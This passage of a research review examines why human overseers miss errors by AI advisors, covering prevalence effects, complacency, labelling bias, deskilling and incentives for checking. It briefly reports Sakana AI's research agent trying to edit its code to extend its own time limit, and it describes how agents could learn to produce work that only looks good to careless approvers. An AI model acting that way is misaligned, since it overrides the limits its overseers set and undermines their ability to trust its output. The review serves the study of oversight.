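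How people learn that targets are rare also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments that gave people feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as targets when targets become rarer. Many overseers rarely find out whether they were right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in workplaces.

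### When a strict criterion makes sense

A reader who raises the criterion for a rare target is not being careless. Let π be the prevalence and k the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The reader does least harm by reporting a target only when the evidence is at least

(1 − π)/(kπ)

times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without. If both errors are equally bad (k = 1), the evidence must favour a target by 1 to 1 at 50% prevalence and by 99 to 1 at 1% prevalence.

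Suppose that 100 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer and the reader has a d′ of 2. Under the standard model with equal spreads, the reader's errors depend on the criterion as follows.

| Criterion suited to | Evidence needed | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence, equal costs | 1 to 1 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1% prevalence, equal costs | 99 to 1 | 90 | 5 |
| 1% prevalence, a miss 50 times as bad | about 2 to 1 | 26 | 890 |

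The same reader misses 16 cancers with the first criterion and 90 with the second. The second leads to only 95 errors in total, compared with 1,587 for the first, so it would be the right choice if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. When a miss is 50 times as bad, the second criterion does about twice as much harm as the third. The people in the experiments above did not shift their criterion nearly as far as the second one, perhaps because they cared more about finding targets than about their total number of errors.

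Evans and colleagues think the shift toward stricter judgments is usually sensible, since a person who sees something odd in the sky is right to doubt that it is a flying saucer, but that it may not suit medical screening. If the two sets of error rates in their study applied to 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, reading as in the test session would find about five more cancers than reading as in the clinic. It would also raise about 700 more false alarms, or roughly 130 for each extra cancer, so the clinic's stricter reading is better unless a missed cancer is more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm can lead to a needle biopsy and, as Kunar and colleagues note, to worry that lasts up to a year. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, argues that fewer false alarms don't easily make up for more missed cancers, and suggests that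 low prevalence may cause about half of the misses in screening.

### When a computer marks the image

An AI advisor that marks suspicious areas could offset the prevalence effect by showing people where to look. Kunar and colleagues tested this with novices and simulated marks. In their second experiment, 24 people searched 5,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these 100, appeared in the wrong place in 20 and was absent from the other 20. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

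The researchers then made the search harder by using four kinds of cancer and four kinds of harmless lump. The table shows the share of cancers that people missed when 2% of images contained a cancer. Different people took part in each experiment.

| | No aid | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | Aid showed no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Several kinds of mass | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

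Correct boxes helped in both tasks. With one kind of cancer, people who had the aid were two and a half times as likely to miss an unmarked cancer as people who had no aid. Averaged over all 100 cancers, people with the aid missed about 11.5%, no better than the 10.2% without it. On these figures, an aid that left some cancers unmarked would have to mark at least 77% of all cancers to reduce misses. However, the people with the aid also searched five times as many images, so fatigue may explain part of the difference.

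Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance on the aid, but the prevalence effect may explain much of the same pattern. An image with a box had a 6.4% chance of containing a cancer, and an image without one had a chance of about 0.5%. People who knew that the aid usually marked cancers had good reason to think a cancer was very unlikely in an unmarked image, and so to want more evidence before reporting one and to stop looking sooner. The aid makes cancers rarer among the images it leaves unmarked, where only the overseer can catch them.

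The harder task complicates this account, because there people missed unmarked cancers slightly less often with the aid than without it. They also raised far more false alarms, reporting masses on 13% of healthy images without the aid, but on 32% of unmarked and 47% of marked healthy images with it. With the aid, people missed about 10% of all cancers, half as many as without it, but at least part of this gain came from being more willing to report a mass. They also missed about as many cancers when masses were rare as when half of the images had one, mainly because misses with the aid were high at both rates.

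The participants were novices searching for pasted-in cancers that were easy to recognise once they looked at them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a radiologist would miss an unmarked tumour. Kunar later found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before seeing the marks.

### AI advisors that learn from people's misses

An AI advisor can pick up the prevalence effect from the people who label its training data. If they miss a third of the cancers, an image classifier trained on their labels learns to call faint cancers healthy. A developer who tests the classifier against labels from the same people will count these mistakes as correct. Human checking after release may not help, because a checker who misses the same cancers will confirm the classifier's wrong answers, and the developer may then train it on those confirmations.

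Organisations often try to remove labelling errors by asking several people to label each image and taking the majority vote. This helps only if each person is more often right than wrong. If seven people each miss a cancer 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority misses it about 13% of the time. If each misses it 51% of the time, the majority misses it about 52% of the time.

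In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from earlier experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. As blasts became rarer, students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. When blasts made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the images, majority votes of seven students made fewer errors of both kinds than individuals did. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them and majorities missed slightly more. When 90% did, majorities were worse than individuals on false alarms.

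They then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants saw a stream of unlabelled cell images, of which 20% were blasts. Another third of the images had known answers, and participants learned straight away whether they had judged those correctly. The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the known-answer images for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

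When blasts made up 20% of the images with feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50% of those images, individuals missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the share of blasts in the unlabelled images was the same. The mix of known answers people were shown therefore changed how readily they called a cell a blast.

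Pooling nine yes-or-no answers, with feedback at 20%, still left 28% of the blasts missed. Pooling probabilities did better, because a hesitant "no" counts for more than a confident one. The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities with the formula

ln(y/(1 − y)) = α ln(x/(1 − x)) + β

where x is the original probability, y is the corrected one, and the known-answer images determine α and β. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, a rating of 35% becomes 62%, and "probably not" turns into "probably".

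Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%, and pooling the corrected answers barely helped. The pooled ratings were far too low. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the cells rated between 29% and 43% were blasts. When Epping and colleagues applied the correction formula again to the pooled ratings, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

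This second correction kept the cells in the same order, from least to most suspicious, so it could only move the criterion. It worked because the pooled ratings already separated the two kinds of cell well. By a rough calculation, d′ was about 1.5 for individuals and 3.2 for the corrected crowd. Pooling removed much of the random error in people's judgments but not their shared reluctance to say "blast".

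Classifiers inherited most of the labellers' misses. With feedback at 20%, classifiers trained on the pooled yes-or-no answers missed 24% of the blasts in new images, compared with 28% in the labels themselves. Classifiers trained on the twice-corrected labels, with the same feedback, missed the fewest.

Blasts, at 20% prevalence, are far more common than cancers in a screening clinic, so the method still needs testing on rare targets. At a prevalence of 0.3%, a set of 1,000 known-answer images would contain about three cancers, too few to estimate the correction reliably. An organisation would have to add more cancers to the set and account for the set's higher prevalence when applying the correction. It would also need a better source of known answers than the labellers, such as biopsies.

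## Why do people stop checking a reliable advisor?

People often miss rare events, including the errors of an advisor that is nearly always right. Overseers also have less reason to look for errors, because checking nearly always confirms the advice. People who only watch a system can also gradually lose the skills needed to correct it. Psychologists were describing these problems in factories and cockpits by the early 1980s.

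### The operator's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the people who run chemical plants and other industrial processes. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operators with the tasks nobody worked out how to automate and the job of watching the computer.

Bainbridge argued that nobody can do this kind of monitoring well. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm could monitor the display instead, but somebody would have to notice when the alarm failed. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

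Even a fully alert operator cannot check each of a computer's decisions as it happens, because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to run the process, it may also be too poor to assess the results.

Bainbridge's argument is too pessimistic for many AI advisors, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a crossword clue, and an overseer may know something the advisor doesn't. Bainbridge also did not measure how much less people check when a system works well.

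### Watching four gauges

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first such measurements. In the main experiment, described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation.

The participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. They also had to back up an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. The system usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting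 pointer and press a key.

For half of the participants, the system's reliability stayed the same through all four half-hour sessions. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other half, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, people whose system kept changing caught more of the faults it missed, and after 40 minutes they were catching over 80%. People whose system stayed the same caught about a third on average. The researchers turned the automated system off for the last 20 minutes. People used to a constant system then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others.

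The share of missed faults that people caught did not differ significantly between a constant system that caught 14 of 16 faults and one that caught only 9. But with six people at each level, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. If people caught a third of the missed faults at both levels, they and the system together caught about 92% of all faults when the system was good and 71% when it was poor. Someone who caught 80% of the missed faults would have raised the total to about 91% even with the poor system.

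### Attention goes to whatever needs it

People seem to have neglected the gauges because they had two other jobs to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who only had to watch the gauges detected the system's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

In 2010, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that had followed and explained complacency as a result of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to a source that rarely needs it. This improves their results on the other tasks and does no harm until the system fails, so the habit gets stronger.

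The review found complacency in experts as well as novices. Expert pilots are better at reading a gauge but don't necessarily look at it more often, and they have usually had more time to see the system work. The review also found that simple practice does not cure complacency and that instructions do not prevent people from following wrong advice. People generally know already that the system can fail, and a warning doesn't give them more attention for checking it.

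In the 1992 report's experiment, the researchers told participants that the automated system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. But they also told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence of a human failing than it first appears.

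A changing system kept people alert, which attention alone does not explain. The researchers thought that people form a fixed opinion of a system that always behaves the same way and stop revising it. People have more reason to keep checking a system whose reliability varies, because each check may reveal a change.

### Three ways to miss the same error

Researchers often use "complacency" for three different processes that can all end in a missed error.

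| Process | What happens | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | The overseer keeps watching but notices less | After a long watch for something rare, even with no other task |
| Withdrawal of attention | The overseer looks less often | When a usually reliable system competes with other tasks |
| Accepting a stated answer | The overseer looks at the case and still goes along with wrong advice | Even with one case and plenty of time |

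In the gauge experiments, people who had only the gauges to watch kept catching the failures, which suggests that the others missed them because they had withdrawn their attention. The right remedy depends on the cause. A rest break may restore vigilance, but it won't help a person who has three things to watch at once. Neither a break nor a lighter workload will do much for someone who reads the evidence and accepts the wrong answer anyway.

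### Wrong marks with an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the habit of accepting a stated answer. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a list saying which of its five answers were correct. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the existing mark and others that an AI had, and asked them to give their own.

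When the existing mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the existing one, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap with the colleague's label.

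When the existing mark was too lenient, teachers' marks were 1.9 points from the fair mark with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI label. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to an AI only when it is harsh. But the confidence interval for the difference between the labels runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the AI label could have had a similar effect on lenient marks as on harsh ones. The label also mattered much less than the wrong mark itself, since teachers were still well over a point from the fair mark on average even when they thought a colleague had given the wrong one.

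Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent, but this is doubtful because teachers rated the marker only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions of the experiment.

The effect of the label on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or said they were good with technology. It was small and not significant among the others, although the differences between groups were uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that telling people that AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to learn when their own judgment is likely to be wrong. The experiment did not test training, but the researchers are developing a training programme.

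Attitudes and effort may explain why people accept errors in other cases. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people who were sceptical of AI detected its errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, and that attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors. People also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value as well as flag the error, which took more work than accepting the AI's answer.

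### The first failure after a good record

A long run of right answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. An advisor that is wrong in 3% of cases will give 100 right answers in a row about 5% of the time, so an overseer who has seen such a run still can't be sure that the error rate is below 3%.

Overseers also often see fewer errors than the advisor makes. Suppose an advisor errs in 3% of cases, and the overseer notices a third of the errors and never hears about the rest. The advisor then appears to err in 1% of cases. The overseer sensibly checks less, notices fewer errors and thinks even better of the advisor.

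Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested how people respond to a single failure in a 1996 experiment with the same kind of flight simulation. People who had all three jobs were worse at noticing the failure than at noticing faults when they monitored the gauges without automation. More of them noticed it when it happened in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only watched the gauges noticed it equally well early and late.

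In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic cockpit simulators had to notice something they had no reason to expect. They compared the pilots' miss rates with the predictions of a model in which people look at things that stand out, are likely to change, take little effort to look at and matter for the task. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the miss rates. The model implies that pilots will rarely look at a system that has never failed, and so will tend to miss its first failure unless the failure is conspicuous. This is indirect evidence about advisors, because not all the unexpected events were failures of automation.

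Failures in some automated systems are also hard to notice. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller can keep compensating for a developing fault, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the process is out of control. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously. AI advisors often don't, since a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one.

However, a good early record does not always make people careless. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how well people did. That counts against a strong effect of first impressions, although a few early suggestions are a much shorter record than months of working with a system.

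### Supervising AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help, give the overseer more to check than a single recommendation does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the built-in checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. For example, one function that was meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

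Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that their code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these participants had stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but often they just reran the example they were given or asked the agent to review its own work. To find the refund error, they needed a test such as making a charge, refunding the same amount and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In about half of the cases, participants never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five cases they produced it but didn't realise what it meant, rather like Bainbridge's operators copying down numbers.

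An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had failed the checks on the previous task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and some defects were much easier to find than others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

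Showing people their errors may have had a longer-lasting effect. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the last three. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

The agent in this experiment was wrong on four of six tasks, so the results can't show how people supervise an agent that rarely fails. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, suggest that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Older research makes this plausible, but they base it on experience and fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and did not compare how people check more and less reliable agents.

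They also give an example of a failure that someone looking only at the finished work could miss. In 2024, Sakana AI tested an agent meant to do scientific research by itself. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and if that includes careless approvals, the next version of an agent may learn to produce work that looks good to a careless user. The paper argues from earlier research and does not measure how often either problem happens.

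### Losing the skill to check

In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Regular use of AI agents was not associated with a similar difference.

An overseer's skill matters even if they get no better at recognising bad advice. In the simple model used earlier for time pressure, the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides is p/(1 − p), where p is the share of cases the overseer would get right alone. If p falls from 80% to 70%, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.3, so the advisor has to be less accurate before overriding it helps.

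Bainbridge explained why automation might erode operators' skills. People lose the fine timing of physical skills they don't use, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Operators who once ran a plant by hand can rely on what they learned then, but the next generation may never learn it. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for this reason, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act at once. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

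The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics now use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

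The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review suggests that the patients may have differed, that detection may vary with the season, or that it may already have been falling. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) notes that other researchers have disputed that AI caused the fall in detection and that the journal has published a correction to the paper.

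A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

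| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues then took it away and, after adjusting for differences between patients, found that neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The estimate for them also doesn't rule out a moderate decline, since the confidence interval extends to odds of detection 24% lower than before. The less experienced doctors were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither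 study lasted long enough to show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the beginning.

Bauer also offers a model of how much practice a person needs in order to keep their skill. Suppose a person works through a share m of cases and simply approves the AI's answer in the rest. Skill fades at a rate γ in the cases they approve, and grows at a rate φ in the cases they work through if the AI was wrong, which happens in a share q of them. Skill then stays constant when mφq = (1 − m)γ, or

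m = γ/(γ + φq)

A person has to work through more cases when the AI errs less often. Bauer estimates that they have to work through 75% of cases in software development, where he assumes the AI errs 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, where he assumes it errs 10% of the time.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. That seems wrong for many skills, because a radiologist who reads a scan gets practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly. If every case a person works through maintains their skill equally, the error rate no longer affects the formula and a better AI doesn't require more practice.

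### When checking less is reasonable

Checking takes time that an overseer could spend on something else, so it may be sensible to check a very reliable advisor less often than a poor one. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone who can look at a gauge only part of the time will miss some faults even on the best possible schedule, so a missed fault does not prove that they looked too rarely. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to compare how often they look with how often they should, which depends on how often the system fails and how much harm a missed failure would do.

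Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before the coding experiment. The users said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they had little time or when the AI had done well before. Some skipped checks on purpose, but others said they had sometimes not noticed they were being careless until something went wrong.

Even without knowing exactly how much checking is right, we can see whether people's checking depends on the things it should. How much people check should depend on how often the advisor errs, but in the 1992 experiment the share of the system's misses that people caught did not differ significantly between a system that missed 7 faults in 16 and one that missed 2 in 16. A label should not matter when the person has evidence that settles the question, yet an AI label affected the teachers' marks even though each teacher had a list showing exactly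 which answers were right. Without that list, the label might have been a reason to trust a mark if AI graders were known to be more accurate than colleagues.

We would expect people who choose to check less to be less sure of the result. In the coding experiment, participants who missed a defect spent about half as long on the task as those who found one (5.8 minutes versus 10.8) but were nearly as confident. This suggests that many of them were not knowingly accepting a risk to save time.

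Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to err in 5% of tasks or in 50%, and so expects an error in 27.5% of tasks. One failure should raise that estimate to about 46%, and one correct result after that should lower it only to about 43%. The user should then be nearly as careful after the correct result as before it. If the drop from 50% to 9% of defects fixed holds up with more than six people, it would be far too large for this small change in the estimate to explain.

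## Do higher stakes or better incentives make people check more?

In search theory, how much an overseer should check depends on how often the advisor errs, how long a check takes and how much harm an uncaught mistake does. People should therefore check much more when mistakes are more harmful, but experiments on whether people actually check more have had mixed results.

### How much checking is worth doing

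Suppose that an AI has drafted a report, and an overseer reads it looking for a mistake that may not be there. If there is one and the overseer searches steadily, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find a mistake. If k is five minutes, then five minutes of checking catches 63% of mistakes and ten minutes catches 86%. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who studied how navies should search for submarines, published this formula in 1946 and later worked out how a searcher should divide limited effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies both results to people who check an AI's work.

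Let q be the advisor error rate, R the minutes it takes to repair a mistake that the overseer finds, and c the minutes of work that an uncaught mistake costs later. The first minute of checking finds a mistake with a probability of about q/k, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q(c − R)/k is more than 1, or

q > k/(c − R)

If k is 5, R is 10 and c is 600 (ten hours), the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The overseer should check an advisor that errs more often than that and simply accept the advice of one that errs less often. Each further minute finds less than the one before, and checking stops being worthwhile after

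V = k ln(q(c − R)/k)

minutes. The table gives the threshold and the best checking time per draft for three costs, still with k = 5 and R = 10.

| Cost of an uncaught mistake | Threshold | Advisor errs in 10% of drafts | Advisor errs in 1% | Advisor errs in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | no checking | no checking | no checking |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes | no checking |
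| 100 hours | 0.08% | 23.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

Higher stakes should therefore make a large difference. When an advisor errs in 1% of drafts, the best overseer catches 15% of the mistakes if each one wastes ten hours and 92% if each one wastes a hundred.

A more accurate AI, however, does not lead to fewer mistakes in the finished work as long as checking is still worthwhile. If a mistake wastes ten hours, the best overseer misses mistakes in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI errs in 10% of drafts or in 2%, because they check less when the AI is more accurate. Making mistakes easier to find does reduce the number that get through, because it lowers k and therefore the threshold.

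The formula assumes that the overseer never replaces a right answer with a wrong one and that there is always more to check. But someone who compares nine figures with their sources is done after nine comparisons. The formula also assumes that the overseer knows the advisor's error rate, which takes a lot of work to establish. To be 95% sure that an advisor errs in less than 0.85% of drafts, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no mistakes.

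Overestimating the advisor does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an advisor errs in 10% of drafts, the overseer believes the rate is 1%, and each missed error wastes ten hours. The overseer saves about 12 minutes of their own time on each draft but loses about 33 minutes overall because of the mistakes they miss. An overseer who believes an advisor is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

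Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affects AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short briefs containing nine financial figures, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each uncaught mistake as ten hours. The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer so, it let no mistakes through. When he told it 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer was in a much easier position than a person, who would have to guess how long lookups take and how much time mistakes waste.

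### When someone else pays for the mistake

The formula includes the whole loss from a mistake, but the overseer often bears only part of it, and the rest falls on a patient, a customer or an employer. If an overseer cares about only a tenth of the ten-hour loss, c is 60 for them and their threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%. So they have no reason to check an advisor that errs in 5% of drafts, even though about nine minutes of checking per draft would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted.

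An employer could try to close this gap by paying for accuracy. Bastani and Cachon (2025) found that this becomes very expensive as AI improves, and they call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The simplest version takes only a few lines. Suppose a thorough check costs the overseer effort worth g and catches a share h of the advisor's errors, and the employer pays w for every right final answer. An overseer who just accepts the advice is right in 1 − q of cases. Checking adds qh to that, so it is worth the overseer's effort only if

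w × qh ≥ g, or w ≥ g/(qh)

To make checking worthwhile, the payment for a right answer has to grow in proportion to 1/q, where q is the advisor's error rate. If a check costs the overseer 50 pence of effort and catches half of the errors, the employer must pay £10 per right answer when the advisor errs in 10% of cases, £100 when it errs in 1% and £1,000 when it errs in 0.1%. Nearly all of this money rewards answers that would have been right without a check.

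Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that more elaborate incentive rules don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. These include bonuses for a good overall record, random audits of ordinary cases and payments for agreeing with other overseers. Such rules fail because a diligent overseer's record looks almost the same as a lazy one's when errors are rare. If an advisor errs in 0.1% of cases, someone who accepts all its advice has a perfect record over 100 cases about 90% of the time, compared with about 95% for someone who catches half of the errors.

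As the advisor's error rate q falls, the necessary payment may grow much more slowly under the best of these rules than under a simple payment per right answer. For an overseer who doesn't mind risk, Yin and colleagues prove only that the payment under these rules must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/q. If q falls from 1% to 0.01%, this minimum doubles, while a payment per right answer would have to rise a hundredfold.

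The result also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. With an advisor that errs in 0.1% of cases, a £1,000 fine for each uncaught error would give the overseer as much reason to check as a £1,000 payment for each right answer. An overseer who checks would pay the fine in only one case in 2,000, or 50 pence per case on average, and a slightly higher wage could make up for that. Few people could pay such a fine, but doctors and pilots who may lose their licence face a similar penalty. However, the penalty also falls on people who checked properly and missed the error, and it works only if errors come to light.

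According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Bastani and Cachon work, firms may respond by delaying a better AI, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, found a similar effect in a separate model of investment work. A better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so the worker can command more pay.

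Relying on the AI alone is the right choice when its error rate is below the threshold for checking. The paradox causes losses when the total benefit of checking to everyone exceeds its cost, but the employer would have to pay far more than that cost to get people to check.

Knowledge at Wharton also reports that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. The arithmetic supports this. If the advisor's errors cluster in a recognisable group of cases where it is wrong 40% of the time, paying £2.50 per right answer there is enough to make the same 50-pence check worthwhile.

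### Paying for planted errors

Sentinel cases solve the incentive problem in theory. Suppose the employer makes a share ρ of the cases sentinels, with wrong advice in each, and pays a bonus b whenever the overseer gets one right. The overseer can't tell which cases they are without checking. Checking every case then earns an extra ρhb per case on average, and is worth the effort if

ρh × b ≥ g, or b ≥ g/(ρh)

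The bonus needed doesn't depend on the advisor's error rate. Suppose one case in 20 is a sentinel, and a check again costs 50 pence and catches half of the errors. A £20 bonus for each sentinel caught is then enough to cover the cost of checking. An overseer who checks every case earns it in one case in 40, so it costs the employer an average of 50 pence per case, whether the advisor errs in 10% of cases or in 0.001%.

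Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of sentinels. The employer can alter the AI's answers, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce unnatural-looking errors. It can also reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural but may be scarce. If overseers learn to recognise the sentinels, they can check those and ignore the rest.

The proof assumes that an overseer who checks never spoils a right answer, so it doesn't account for a weakness in the scheme. A bonus for rejecting wrong advice on sentinels gives people a reason to distrust all advice. If they lose nothing by rejecting good advice, the detrimental override rate can rise along with the corrective one, and because natural errors are rare, catching more of them may not make up for the damage. An employer could prevent this by also including cases where the advice is known to be right and docking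 pay for overriding it.

Yin and colleagues ran experiments with survey and protein data, using a formula to set the overseers' effort, but did not test the scheme on people. For the scheme to work, real overseers would have to understand the bonus and respond to it roughly in line with the formula.

### Why an overseer may never learn which is better

Both the checking rule and the payment schemes assume that overseers know how often the advisor errs. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, uses a mathematical model to show why overseers may never learn this, even after many cases.

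The model describes someone who supervises a machine in repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy reveals whether the patient has cancer, but a doctor who decides against one doesn't learn whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

Suppose the machine recommends 100 biopsies, and the doctor performs 60 and finds cancer in 30. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 patients might have cancer, so between 30 and 70 of the machine's recommendations were right. The doctor can't narrow that range without doing biopsies that seem unnecessary. Bail judges are in a similar position with the defendants they detain.

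High stakes make it harder for people to learn whether a machine's advice is better than their own judgment. A doctor could learn more by sometimes following the machine against their own judgment, but a doctor who wants the best outcome for the current patient won't experiment. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a person may never settle on whether to trust the machine, regularly overruling it without ever dismissing it completely. They may also come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. People who keep overruling a better machine are therefore not necessarily averse to algorithms, according to ESMT Berlin (2023), the researchers' business school.

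### When a better AI makes a worse pair

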